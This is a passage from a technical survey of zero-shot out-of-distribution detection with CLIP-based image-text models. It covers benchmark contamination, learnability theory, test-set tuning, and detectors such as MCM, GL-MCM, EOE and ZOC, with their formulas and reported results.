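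Benchmarks often violate the first assumption. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check of Places, a collection of scene photographs that researchers commonly use as OOD images for ImageNet, in which 59.5% of the sampled images belonged to an ImageNet class. They found the same problem in 26% of images from SUN, another scene collection. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, the benchmark counts it as an error.

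Classes can also be distinct in name while their images are indistinguishable to the model. CLIP's image encoder works with small pictures: in Esmaeilpour and colleagues' experiments, 224 pixels on each side. Suppose two moth species differ only in a tiny wing mark that disappears at this size. If a known moth x and an unseen moth x′ then produce the same vector, any score computed from that vector gives them the same value:

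if I(x) = I(x′), then S(x) = S(x′)

Adding negative labels or moving the threshold cannot separate the two moths, because both steps come after the encoder.

Partial overlap limits a detector too. Let d be the total variation distance between the vectors of known-class images and those of OOD images. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For any rule based on these vectors, the share of known-class images it accepts can exceed the share of OOD images it accepts by at most d. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, this gives

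FPR95 ≥ 0.95 − d

If d is 0.6, no choice of score can bring FPR95 below 35%.

Cao and colleagues' tests suggest that closely related classes are very hard to tell apart, even when the detector is given the true names of the unseen ones. They split a dataset of bird species in half, treated one half as known, and gave the detector the names of both halves. FPR95 was 61% for the birds, and similar tests gave 58% for car models, 29% for pet breeds and 11% for foods.

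The image encoder may not be the only cause, because these detectors compare images with text vectors, and a text vector can misrepresent its class. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* argues that the text vector of a class name is generally not a reliable stand-in for the images of that class. Using the image vectors better might separate some of the bird species.

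### When OOD detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study whether an algorithm can learn to detect OOD images from examples of the known classes alone. PAC theory describes when an algorithm's results approach the best possible ones as it receives more examples.

Their learner receives n labelled images of the known classes. It then faces a mixture of known-class and OOD images, and does not know the share of OOD images, α. The risk of a classifier h is its average error on this mixture:

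R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

R_in is the detector's error on known-class images, and R_out is its error on OOD images. OOD detection is learnable for a set of situations if, as n grows, a single algorithm can bring the risk close to the lowest achievable value in every situation and for every α.

Overlap between known-class and OOD images can make it impossible to learn the best detector from the training images. Suppose 10% of each kind fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them, and the rest are easy to classify. If a fraction α of test images are OOD, accepting everything in the region gives an error rate of 0.1α, and rejecting everything there gives 0.1(1 − α). When one image in five is OOD, accepting is better, with an error of 2% rather than 8%. When four in five are OOD, rejecting is better by the same margin. The training images contain no OOD examples, so they look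 the same in both cases and can't be used to choose between them. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument and conclude that no algorithm can succeed in every possible situation.

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is unlearnable even when known and unseen classes don't overlap, under conditions that many ordinary classifiers meet. However many pictures of dogs a learner has, it cannot tell exactly where the class ends, and an unseen class could begin just beyond the pictures it has seen. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result by showing that an algorithm still cannot guarantee success with no restrictions on the classifier and as many examples as each situation needs.

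Fang and colleagues did find that learning is possible without overlap when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition. But a 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, each usually with 256 possible values, so the guarantee could require more training images than anyone could collect.

A gap between the known and unseen classes helps much more. If every OOD image is more than a distance τ from every possible known-class image, a learner can accept anything within τ of a training image and reject everything else. It then never accepts an OOD image and rejects fewer known-class images as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this kind of rule works in general, but a single sample size is enough for all cases only if the known-class images also lie within a bounded region. They obtain similar guarantees without a gap when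 the images follow a sufficiently smooth distribution.

Fang and colleagues connect the gap to far-OOD detection, which they find learnable with suitable classifiers. They warn that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap and therefore be unlearnable. A follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the theory to common measures of OOD detection. It again proves several impossibility results, but notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

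These theorems apply only partly to zero-shot detectors. They concern algorithms that learn from images of the known classes and improve with more of them, but a zero-shot detector uses none. The theorems therefore do not prove that such a detector must fail, and their guarantee for far-OOD classes does not cover it. The detector also has information that the learner in the theorems lacks. The word "dog" may help define the limits of the class where a set of dog pictures leaves them unclear. CLIP's pretraining probably included many wolves and foxes, whereas the learner sees only the known classes. The 2022 paper does not discuss zero-shot detectors, so this comparison is an inference from its definitions.

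The argument about overlap still applies to zero-shot detection, because it does not depend on how a detector was made. If known-class and OOD images share the same vectors, any fixed rule makes mistakes on one kind or the other. The better choice still depends on how common OOD images are, which a zero-shot user does not know either.

No zero-shot detector works for every set of unseen classes. If a detector accepts some OOD images at its chosen threshold, someone could build a test from exactly those images, and the detector would get every one wrong. Good results always depend on which unseen classes are in the test, so it matters whether anyone adjusted the detector to suit those classes.

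### Settings and prompts chosen to suit the test

Detectors have numerical settings that researchers must choose. Ansari and colleagues' method compares each negative label with its 10 most similar known names, uses the 5 best-matching labels of each kind for an image, and gives one part of the score a weight of 2. Cao and colleagues subtract a penalty for matching a guessed label. The penalty has a weight of 0.25 in their main results, and they also test weights from 0 to 1. If researchers pick a value because it works best on the OOD test images, the detector has used those images, even though it never trained on them.

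This kind of tuning can make a method appear better when it isn't. Suppose ten settings each have a true FPR95 of 40%, and chance independently shifts each measured result with a standard deviation of two percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will show an FPR95 of about 37%. That three-point difference is larger than some reported gains, such as the average improvement of 2.1 points that Cao and colleagues report over Ming and colleagues' detector in near-OOD tests. Researchers therefore need to report which images they used to choose their settings.

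Esmaeilpour and colleagues say they used MS-COCO's validation images to choose how many words their caption generator proposes for each position in a caption, and they settled on 35. Those images were not part of their OOD tests, so the researchers could have made this choice before anyone picked the unseen classes.

Prompts can contain assumptions too. Cao and colleagues use a different request to the language model for each of three types of test:

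- For far-OOD tests, the model sorts the known classes into broad categories, then names things that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them.
- For near-OOD tests, it names lookalikes for each known class.
- For fine-grained tests, where all the classes are birds, for example, it names other species that are not on the list.

Cao and colleagues describe their method as needing no prior knowledge of the OOD data, but acknowledge that by having three prompts they implicitly assume the user knows which type of test to expect. They consider this a minor restriction, and report that using the far-OOD prompt for everything still beat Ming and colleagues' detector in most cases. For a user who cannot predict the unseen classes, the results with that single prompt are the relevant ones. *Vision Also You Need* also divides its prompts by type of test, with one for near-OOD detection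 and three for far-OOD detection.

An ecologist with a camera in a marsh might photograph an unlisted heron, a fox or a plastic bag, and so cannot choose the right prompt in advance. Combining the answers to all three prompts would pass the audit question, but it would create a different detector that would need its own tests.

Small exceptions to a method's usual procedure deserve the same scrutiny. In one of their two near-OOD tests, which had twenty known classes, Cao and colleagues discarded guessed names whose similarity to a known name was above 85%. Without this filter, the detector would have rejected too many known-class images. The filter uses only the known names, so a developer could build it in advance, but a user with a new list of classes also needs to know whether to use it.

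### Unseen classes in the pretraining data

CLIP's training pairs almost certainly include many of the classes that count as unseen in benchmarks. One could object that a CLIP-based detector's benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would reject classes absent from that training data.

Miyai and colleagues define OOD relative to the user's list, not the pretraining data, which resolves the first part of this objection. Pretraining also passes the audit question, provided it ended before anyone chose the unseen classes. Comparing several pretrained models on the OOD test images and keeping the best one would fail, because that is another form of tuning.

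Exposure to unseen classes may even help make the task possible. A model that has learned from captions to distinguish wolves from dogs is more likely to give them different vectors, and every detector relies on such differences.

A test that uses wolves as the unseen class measures how well a detector rejects an animal that CLIP has probably seen many times. CLIP may have seen few or no photographs of a moth species that nobody has described, and no caption can contain its name. A high AUROC on wolves is therefore weak evidence that the detector would reject the moth.

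## Scoring an image with the known names alone

Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022, scores an image using only the user's list of names and an unmodified image-text model. It is the detector that earlier comparisons attributed to Ming and colleagues. It works like the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier, with text similarities in place of trained logits. The detector first computes the cosine similarity sᵢ(x) between the image x and each of the K known names, put into the prompt "this is a photo of a …". It then divides the similarities by a temperature τ, applies softmax, and keeps the largest value:

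S_MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ(x) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x) / τ)

The temperature is the only setting. CLIP's own classification multiplies cosines by about 100, which amounts to a temperature of 0.01, but Ming and colleagues use 1. Here is how the two compare on a list of three names, with made-up similarities:

| Photograph | dog | cat | horse | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (known) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.9996 |
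| Fox (unseen) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.340 | 0.73 |

With three names, the largest softmax value is at least 1/3, so at τ = 1 both scores are just above the minimum. This doesn't matter for detection, which only requires the dog to score above the fox. But the scores are not probabilities that the image is of a known class, and they shrink as names are added.

CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so at τ = 1 the exponentials are nearly straight lines and the score is close to

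S_MCM(x) ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (s_max − s_mean) / τ)

where s_max is the highest similarity and s_mean is the average over all the names. Both photographs have an average of 0.24, so the formula gives 0.353 for the dog and 0.340 for the fox. At this temperature, then, MCM ranks images by how far their best match stands above their average match. Raising τ further barely changes the order, which explains why Ming and colleagues saw similar performance anywhere from 0.5 to 100.

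At τ = 0.01, the score depends most on how close the second-best name is to the best. The fox scores low because "cat" is only 0.01 behind "dog". The same effect lowers the scores of known images when the list contains similar names. If a husky matches "husky" and "malamute" equally well, neither name can get more than half of the probability. Ming and colleagues tested a score based only on the gap between the two best matches, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known list. It accepted 89% of OOD images at the FPR95 threshold, compared with 43% for MCM.

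### Why softmax helps with CLIP

A simpler detector could skip the softmax and use the highest similarity as the score. It would also rank the dog (0.30) above the fox (0.26), but it could fail on a darker photograph. Suppose a second dog photograph, taken in poor light, has similarities of 0.24, 0.16 and 0.14. Its highest similarity is below the fox's, so the simpler detector would rank this dog below the fox. MCM gives the dark photograph 0.354, the same as the clear one, because softmax depends only on the differences between similarities.

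The same property was a weakness in the earlier example of woven cloth, which matched every name poorly but had the same gaps between its scores as a wolf. Softmax is therefore worth using only if OOD images tend to have small gaps. Ming and colleagues found that an OOD image is usually about equally similar to all the known names, while a known-class image has one match that stands out. They attribute this to contrastive training, which spreads vectors out. In a space with 512 dimensions, spread-out points are all roughly the same distance from each other.

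Training an ordinary classifier, by contrast, already pushes the correct logit well above the rest. Softmax can then exaggerate confidence in a wrong answer, which is one reason the energy score often beats MSP on these classifiers.

Ming and colleagues turn their observation into an assumption. Let ŷ be the name that best matches an OOD image and ŷ₂ the second best. They assume that there is some δ > 0 such that, with probability 1,

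(1 / (K − 1)) · Σ_{i≠ŷ} [s_ŷ₂(x) − sᵢ(x)] < δ

Under this assumption, the highest similarity among the K − 1 names other than the best match is less than δ above the average for those names. The assumption doesn't limit the similarity of the best match itself, so an image of a wolf that strongly resembles "dog" and no other known name can satisfy it.

Their theorem compares MCM at threshold λ with the highest similarity at threshold λ₀. If the assumption holds and the temperature is above

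T = λ(K − 1)(λ₀ + δ − s_ŷ₂) / (Kλ − 1)

then MCM accepts no more OOD images than the simpler score does:

FPR(τ, λ) ≤ FPR₀(λ₀)

The proof is short:

1. MCM accepts an OOD image when Σᵢ exp((sᵢ − s_ŷ) / τ) < 1/λ, which is the formula for the score turned upside down.
2. Because eᵃ ≥ 1 + a for any number a, acceptance implies that the gaps between the best match and the other names add up to more than (K − 1/λ)τ.
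3. Each gap is the distance from the best match to the second best, plus the distance from the second best to the name in question. By the assumption, the second parts average less than δ.
4. The best match must therefore exceed s_ŷ₂ − δ + (K − 1/λ)τ / (K − 1).
5. When τ > T, this number is above λ₀, so the simpler score would have accepted the image too.

To check the condition on real data, Ming and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and plant photographs from iNaturalist as OOD images. They read the approximate values λ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03, s_ŷ₂ = 0.23 and λ = 0.011 off their plots. These give T ≈ 0.65, below their temperature of 1.

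The margin is sensitive to errors in λ. With 100 names, Kλ − 1 is only 0.1, so a small error in λ changes T a lot. If λ were actually 0.0105, T would be about 1.25 and the theorem would not cover a temperature of 1, while a λ of 0.0115 would give a T of 0.46. The calculation also uses one typical value of s_ŷ₂, which varies from image to image. And λ depends on τ, so a user can't simply raise the temperature until it passes a fixed bound.

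The direct measurement is better evidence. In the same test, adding softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points.

### An unlisted breed on a list with many breeds

The plants in that test had little in common with any class on the list. The assumption is less likely to hold for an unseen class that resembles a whole group of known ones.

Suppose a list of 100 names contains 20 dog breeds and 80 unrelated objects, and the image shows a breed that is not on the list. Its similarity is 0.28 with the closest breed, 0.27 with the next, 0.25 with each of the other 18, and 0.17 with each of the objects. Without the best match, the average similarity is about 0.186. The second-best match is 0.084 above that average, nearly three times the δ of 0.03 in the paper's check.

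The assumption requires only that some δ exist, so a large enough δ always satisfies it. But the same δ has to work for every OOD image, and a larger δ raises T. With δ = 0.09 and the paper's other values, T is about 1.3, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything at a temperature of 1.

The picture also gets a high MCM score, about 0.0110, which is right at the paper's approximate threshold. The 80 unrelated objects lower the average, so the best match stands out. A plant with similarities of 0.24 and 0.23 to two names and 0.20 to all the others would score 0.0104, and the detector would reject it.

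If all 100 names were dog breeds, an image of the unlisted breed would match all of them about equally, as the assumption requires. But an image of a listed breed would also match them about equally, with only a slightly higher match for its own name. The gap between the best match and the average would be small for both images, so MCM would separate them poorly.

Even where the theorem applied, it would not ensure that softmax rejects an unlisted breed. It guarantees only that softmax does no worse than the highest similarity alone, and both scores can accept such a breed.

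### Results on ImageNet in 2022

Ming and colleagues ran their largest test with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known list. The OOD images were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The table shows averages over these four collections. CLIP-L/14 is a larger version of CLIP than CLIP-B/16.

| Detector | Trained on labelled ImageNet images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
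| Highest similarity, no softmax, CLIP-B/16 | No | 69.08% | 83.59% |
| MCM, CLIP-B/16 | No | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| MCM, CLIP-L/14 | No | 38.17% | 91.49% |
| MSP, linear layer on CLIP-L/14 | Yes | 53.71% | 85.68% |
| Fort and colleagues' approach, large vision transformer | Yes | 43.65% | 88.96% |
| MOS, a method for long class lists | Yes | 39.97% | 90.11% |
| Energy, linear layer on CLIP-B/16 | Yes | 35.92% | 92.26% |
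| Energy, linear layer on CLIP-L/14 | Yes | 29.42% | 93.50% |

MCM outperformed several, but not all, of the methods that require training, although the paper's introduction presents it as outperforming them. The energy score on a trained linear layer did better than MCM with either version of CLIP, and even the smaller model with energy beat the larger one with MCM.

An FPR95 of 38% still means accepting more than a third of the OOD images, most of which were far-OOD. With the smaller model, MCM accepted 31% of the plants but 58% of the textures. The larger model accepted fewer images from both scene collections but slightly more textures (60%). The scene figures probably overstate the errors, because some of those pictures contain ImageNet objects.

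Combining several differently worded prompts can improve detection. When Ming and colleagues averaged the text vectors of five prompts, including "A blurry photo of a …" and "A photo of many …", the larger model's FPR95 fell from 38.2% to 35.2%. These five prompts worked slightly better than the 80 that Radford and colleagues had written for ImageNet classification. The averaging is done before any test image arrives, so it adds no computation to scoring.

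### Longer lists and similar classes

MCM's error rate rises steeply from short ImageNet lists to long ones. The OOD collections are the same four in every row:

| Known list | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, no softmax |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33% | 2.22% |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60% | 13.93% |
| ImageNet-100 | 32.58% | not reported |
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74% | 69.08% |

One cause is that a longer list of names gives an OOD image more chances of a good match. Its average similarity to the names stays about the same, so the gap between its best match and the average, which MCM measures, grows.

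The length of the list can't be the only cause, though. Ming and colleagues also tested MCM with a list of 101 foods and a list of 200 bird species, and its FPR95 was 1.9% and 7.1% respectively. ImageNet-100 is a random sample of ImageNet classes, so its names cover a much wider range of subjects, and a plant or a street scene is more likely to resemble one of them. The rows of the table are also not perfectly comparable, because the classes in ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 were chosen by hand.

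ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are the lookalike lists described earlier, which Ming and colleagues matched by closeness in WordNet. MCM had an FPR95 of 5.0% with ImageNet-10 as the known list and 12.9% with ImageNet-20. The corresponding rates were 9.4% and 12.5% for MSP on a CLIP model fine-tuned with labelled images, and 78% and 43% for the Mahalanobis score.

MCM does much worse when the list of known classes is long and the unseen classes are similar to them. In the OT-DETECTOR paper, Liu and colleagues report that MCM has an FPR95 of 2.3% with ImageNet-10 as the known list and ImageNet-100 as OOD. With the two swapped, it is 66%, so the detector accepts two thirds of the OOD images. Their rerun of MCM with ImageNet-20 as the known list and ImageNet-10 as OOD gave 17%, four points higher than in the original MCM paper, so small differences between published results for this score deserve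 some caution.

Images with misleading backgrounds are another kind of hard case, and MCM performs well on them. In the earlier test with birds and boats on water, which uses the Waterbirds dataset, MCM's AUROC was 98.4%, compared with 91.0% for the fine-tuned classifier with MSP.

### Looking at parts of the image

CLIP summarises a whole picture in one vector. If a known object takes up only a small corner, most of the vector describes something else, and the object's name may match it poorly. In *GL-MCM*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) add a second score computed from parts of the picture. They point out that most ImageNet pictures of a stretcher also show people, so a detector designed for pictures of a single object would often be wrong.

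CLIP-B/16 divides a picture into a 14-by-14 grid and computes a vector for each region before pooling them into one. GL-MCM (Global-Local Maximum Concept Matching) keeps the regional vectors and projects each of them into the space it shares with the text. If xᵣ is the vector for region r, the local score is the best match between any region and any name:

S_local(x) = maxᵢ,ᵣ exp(sᵢ(xᵣ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(xᵣ) / τ)

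The final score adds the two together, with a weight w on the local part:

S_GL(x) = S_MCM(x) + w · S_local(x)

On ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, GL-MCM lowered average FPR95 from 42.7% to 35.3% and raised AUROC from 90.8% to 91.5%. The local score performs poorly on its own, with an FPR95 of 74%. An OOD image can score high if any one of its 196 regions resembles a known class, and a single region may show too little of a large object to identify it. In two example images, MCM wrongly rejected a small cradle and the local score wrongly rejected a bird that filled the frame, while the combined score accepted both.

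Miyai and colleagues also built tests from MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC, two collections of everyday scenes. Each known-class image contains objects of one known class and at least one object of an unseen class. On the MS-COCO test, which has 60 known classes, FPR95 fell from 74% with MCM to 62% with GL-MCM. On the Pascal-VOC test, which has 14, it fell from 39% to 31%. GL-MCM still accepts 62% of OOD images on the MS-COCO test, which is too many for it to be much use as a filter.

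The benefit also depends on the type of OOD image and the encoder. On ImageNet, GL-MCM's AUROC for textures was slightly lower than MCM's. With ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder, GL-MCM helped most with textures and didn't help at all with plants. Miyai and colleagues say nobody has yet explained such differences between encoders.

They set w to 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for the everyday scenes, and recommend a higher weight when known objects appear alongside other objects. Users can choose the weight based on what their own photographs look like, without knowing anything about the unseen classes. But the two values came from results on these same benchmarks, so the reported gains may be a little optimistic.

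The weight also changes what counts as a known-class image. GL-MCM is designed to accept any picture that contains a known object. This suits someone counting bees on flowers, but not an ecologist whose list includes a common flower and who wants to reject pictures of unlisted moths that land on it.

Liu and colleagues also look at parts of a picture, using 256 random crops. They discard crops whose best-matching name under CLIP differs from that of the whole picture. They rank the rest by the gap between the two best matches and combine the vectors of the top 20 into one. Using this vector with MCM lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 42.7% to 38.7%. The method needs only the known names and one image at a time, but it runs the image encoder hundreds of times per picture, while GL-MCM runs it once.

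The full OT-DETECTOR, which includes this cropping step, reaches an FPR95 of 23.7%, but it does not belong with the scores in this group because it scores test images jointly and works best when the batch is the entire test set. Liu and colleagues also choose the weight between its two component scores separately for each OOD collection, which a user could not do in advance. This tuning makes only a small difference, since their published results average 25.1% with equal weights throughout.

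### Changing what the encoder provides

Other methods change the vectors used to compute the score rather than the score itself. *SeTAR* (2024) replaces some of CLIP's weight matrices with low-rank approximations. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, and a low-rank approximation keeps only some of them, in the hope that the rest contribute more noise than information. A greedy search selects which matrices to approximate and how many components to remove, working from the last layers back and from the image encoder to the text encoder. The method needs no training and can be combined with existing scores.

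Whether such a method needs only names depends on how its search compares versions of the model. If the comparison uses pictures of the known classes, the user has to supply some, even though no training takes place. A variant called SeTAR-FT also fine-tunes the model on known-class data, so it is clearly outside the names-only setting.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) extends MCM with information from the middle of the image encoder. An encoder processes a picture in a series of layers, and MCM uses only the last layer's output. Earlier layers may still contain detail that the last one discards, such as fine texture. The paper examines seven image encoders and finds that early layers are weak by themselves, but combining selected middle layers makes detection more reliable, particularly for models trained contrastively, like CLIP. It selects layers by entropy, a measure of how evenly probability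 is spread over the names. As with SeTAR, the selection has to work without OOD images or labelled pictures of the known classes.

Two other recent methods resemble MCM but use different information. *COOkeD* (2025) combines a score of this kind with classifiers trained on the known classes and, by its own description, leaves the zero-shot setting. *ClusterMine* (2025) takes its concepts from a text corpus instead of using names supplied by the user.

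### The best score depends on the list

Most of these improvements come from tests with ImageNet as the known list. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares scores across several lists and finds that their rankings change from one list to another. In the table below, MaxLogit takes the largest logit without a softmax, which for CLIP ranks images by their highest similarity to a known name. The figures are FPR95, so lower is better.

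| Known list | MaxLogit | MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 60.0% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 28.6% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.2% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.5% | 35.3% | 39.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 3.0% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Bird species | 1.8% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Foods | 3.6% | 7.0% | 7.9% |

On both ImageNet lists, softmax helps and the local score helps a little more. On the digits, birds and foods, scoring without softmax works best and the local score works worst, and the difference is very large for digits.

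The approximation from the start of this section suggests why. A picture of a digit probably matches all ten digit names fairly well, so its best match barely exceeds the average. The overall level of its similarities distinguishes it from a photograph of a street, but softmax discards that level. On a varied list such as ImageNet's, most names are unrelated to any given picture, so the gap between the best match and the average is informative and the level is less so.

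Ming and colleagues' own results show an early sign of this. When the known classes were pet breeds, the highest similarity alone had an average FPR95 of 0.14%, compared with 1.70% for MCM. Both figures were so low that the difference attracted little attention, and Ming and colleagues described the two scores as performing similarly on such easy tasks.

A user can tell from the names whether a list is narrow or varied, and could use that to choose between the two scores without any images. But MaxLogit's advantage on narrow lists comes mainly from OOD images unrelated to the list's subject. If the list names bird species, an unlisted bird would also match those names well, and this high similarity would count towards accepting it.

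### What similarity to the known names leaves out

MCM and the highest similarity both score an image using only its similarities with the K known names. Two images with the same similarities get the same score, even if the image encoder gave them different vectors. With three names, both methods reduce a vector of 512 numbers to three similarities, and MCM uses only the differences between them.

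A long list of known names preserves much more information about the image than a short one. A thousand similarities can be enough to reconstruct the direction of the image's vector, so they may still contain information about an unseen class. But a fixed formula cannot distinguish the pattern of similarities produced by an unlisted breed from that produced by an unusual photograph of a listed one. The regional vectors of GL-MCM and the middle layers of an encoder add information about the image, but it can still be compared only with the known names.

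The wolf image from earlier has similarities of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.21 to "dog", "cat" and "horse". A blurred photograph of a dog could easily have the same three values, and then no threshold on MCM would accept the dog and reject the wolf. The two images might still differ in their similarity to a word outside the list, such as "wolf". If that similarity is 0.31 for the wolf image and 0.24 for the dog photograph, a detector that included the word could tell them apart.

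## Adding candidate names for unseen classes

A detector can make use of words such as "wolf" by adding negative labels to the user's list. An image then scores high if it matches the known names much better than it matches the negative labels. With K known names and M negative labels, the usual formula is

S(x) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ(x) / τ) / [Σᵢ exp(sᵢ(x) / τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ(x) / τ)]

where sᵢ(x) is the image's cosine similarity to known name i and nⱼ(x) is its similarity to negative label j. The score is the share of the softmax probability that falls on known names. Without any negative labels it equals 1 for every image, so the choice of labels determines what the detector can reject.

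The fox photograph from the previous section had similarities of 0.26, 0.25 and 0.21 to "dog", "cat" and "horse", and the dog photograph had 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20. Here are their scores at τ = 0.01 with different negative labels, again with made-up similarities:

| Negative labels | Similarity to the fox photograph | Similarity to the dog photograph | Fox score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cathedral" and "carburettor" | 0.14 and 0.15 | 0.14 and 0.15 | 0.99998 | 1.00000 |
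| The same two plus "coyote" | 0.28 for "coyote" | 0.25 for "coyote" | 0.157 | 0.993 |
| The same two plus "fox" | 0.31 for "fox" | 0.24 for "fox" | 0.009 | 0.998 |

"Cathedral" and "carburettor" have almost no effect because, at this temperature, a label 0.11 below the best match counts for about one sixty-thousandth as much. Adding "fox" drops the fox's score to 0.009 and barely changes the dog's. "Coyote" is the wrong name, but it still lowers the fox's score a lot because it matches the picture better than any known name does. An added name can therefore be inexact, as long as it is close to the name of the unseen class.

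### True names of the unseen classes

The easiest way to get good coverage is to use an oracle vocabulary, which contains the true names of the test's unseen classes. Fort and colleagues did this with the formula above. They called it a very weak form of outlier exposure, which normally trains a detector on images of outliers instead of using their names.

In the test described earlier, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as OOD, adding the true names of the OOD classes raised AUROC to 94.7% (the paper's introduction gives 94.8%). With the two datasets swapped, AUROC rose from 89.2% to the same 94.7%. The two final figures have to agree because both tests use the same 110 labels. Swapping the known and OOD names changes every score from S to 1 − S, which reverses the ranking of the images. Swapping the known and OOD images also reverses which images should rank higher, so AUROC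 stays the same.

Their tests with photographs of house numbers gave a more realistic result. With the CIFAR-100 names as the known list, adding "number" as the only negative label raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. A user who has some idea of what might turn up could add words like this by hand. For example, an ecologist with a moth camera could add "leaf", "spider" and "raindrop".

Fort and colleagues also tried to create negative labels without naming the unseen classes, by putting "the opposite of" before each known name. The AUROC was 61% with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and 72% with CIFAR-10, both lower than with the known names alone. Internet captions seldom describe a picture as the opposite of a dog, so CLIP probably learned little about what the phrase excludes, and its vector for "the opposite of dog" may be close to its vector for "dog".

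This formula is very sensitive to the temperature τ. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a detector the 1,000 ImageNet names and the true names of the classes in the four usual OOD collections. Average FPR95 was 64% at τ = 1 and 14.7% at τ = 0.01, the lowest they knew of on this benchmark. At τ = 1 the score mostly compares the image's average similarity to each list, so one strong match among a thousand names barely changes it. At this temperature, the dog in the example above would score 0.516 and the fox 0.509 with all three negative labels.

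### Names guessed by a language model

A user who doesn't know the unseen classes can ask a language model to guess them. One such method, EOE (Envisioning Outlier Exposure) by Cao and colleagues, uses a separate prompt for each type of test: far-OOD, near-OOD and fine-grained.

The far-OOD request contains all K known names and asks for L guesses in total. It still works with the 1,000 ImageNet names because the language model first sorts them into broad categories. The near-OOD request goes out once per known class and asks for l guesses each time, or K × l in total. The detector then deletes any guess spelled the same as a known name, but this doesn't catch synonyms. The fine-grained request also specifies what kind of thing the list contains, such as birds.

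Cao and colleagues give "horse" and "zebra" as an example of a near-OOD pair, but the near-OOD request is for lookalikes outside the known class's primary group. A language model that followed this literally might leave out "zebra", the kind of name the detector needs most.

EOE doesn't use the shared formula. It applies softmax at τ = 1 to all the known and guessed names together, then takes the largest probability on each side:

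S_EOE(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x) − β · maxⱼ qⱼ(x)

Here pᵢ is the probability of known name i, qⱼ is the probability of guessed name j, and β is 0.25. Using only the largest pᵢ and the largest qⱼ avoids the averaging problem that the sum has at τ = 1.

On ImageNet-1k, EOE's average FPR95 over the four usual OOD collections was 30.1%, compared with 42.8% for MCM. FPR95 fell from 31% to 12% on plants, but only from 57.9% to 57.5% on textures. Guessed names that resemble ImageNet's broad categories are probably those of other objects and animals, which have little in common with a picture of a woven surface. With the true names of the texture classes, the same formula had an FPR95 of 24%, so the missing names explain much of the failure.

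Cao and colleagues also tested four shorter lists, of birds, cars, foods and pets, against the same collections. Average FPR95 was 0.21% for EOE, 2.68% for MCM, and 0.69% for the highest similarity alone, which uses no candidate names. Cao and colleagues present the gap between EOE and MCM as the gain on far-OOD detection, but most of it comes from comparing EOE with a score that does poorly on narrow lists.

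The average gain over MCM on fine-grained tests was 3.6 percentage points. A language model should be most useful on these tests, since it can list bird species that the user left out. But CLIP often can't distinguish the species, as the earlier bird test with true names showed.

### Words from a caption of the test image

EOE fixes its guesses before any image arrives. ZOC, the detector from Esmaeilpour and colleagues, produces new negative labels for each image instead. It adds a text decoder to CLIP, a network that takes CLIP's representation of an image and generates a caption one word at a time. Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained the decoder on MS-COCO captions and left CLIP's own encoders unchanged. For each test image, the detector works as follows:

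1. The decoder generates a caption. At each position it keeps the 35 most probable words instead of only the best one.
2. The detector pools all these words and adds them to the known names, with exact duplicates counted once.
3. It puts each word into the prompt "This is a photo of a …" and computes its similarity to the image.
4. It applies softmax to the similarities and adds up the probability on the generated words.

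The original paper uses this total as the score, so a high value means the image's class is unseen. Subtracting the total from one gives the shared formula from the start of this section.

Keeping 35 words per position gives a wider range of labels than the single best caption, which would be more accurate but contain only a few useful nouns. This range can make up for a missing name. In one example, the known classes were six from CIFAR-10 and the picture showed a boat. The generated labels didn't include "boat", but others matched the picture well enough for the detector to reject it.

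The table gives AUROC on the five near-OOD tasks used to test ZOC, most of which were made by splitting one dataset into known and unseen classes. The CAC column gives results for a classifier that started from CLIP's weights and was then trained on labelled images of the known classes.

| Test | MSP with CLIP, known names only | CAC with CLIP, trained on labelled images | ZOC |
|---|---|---|---|
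| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unseen | 88.0% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 known and 80 unseen | 78.1% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| 4 CIFAR-10 vehicles known, 10 CIFAR-100 animals unseen | 94.9% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| 4 CIFAR-10 vehicles known, 50 CIFAR-100 animals unseen | 95.0% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 20 known and 180 unseen | 80.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
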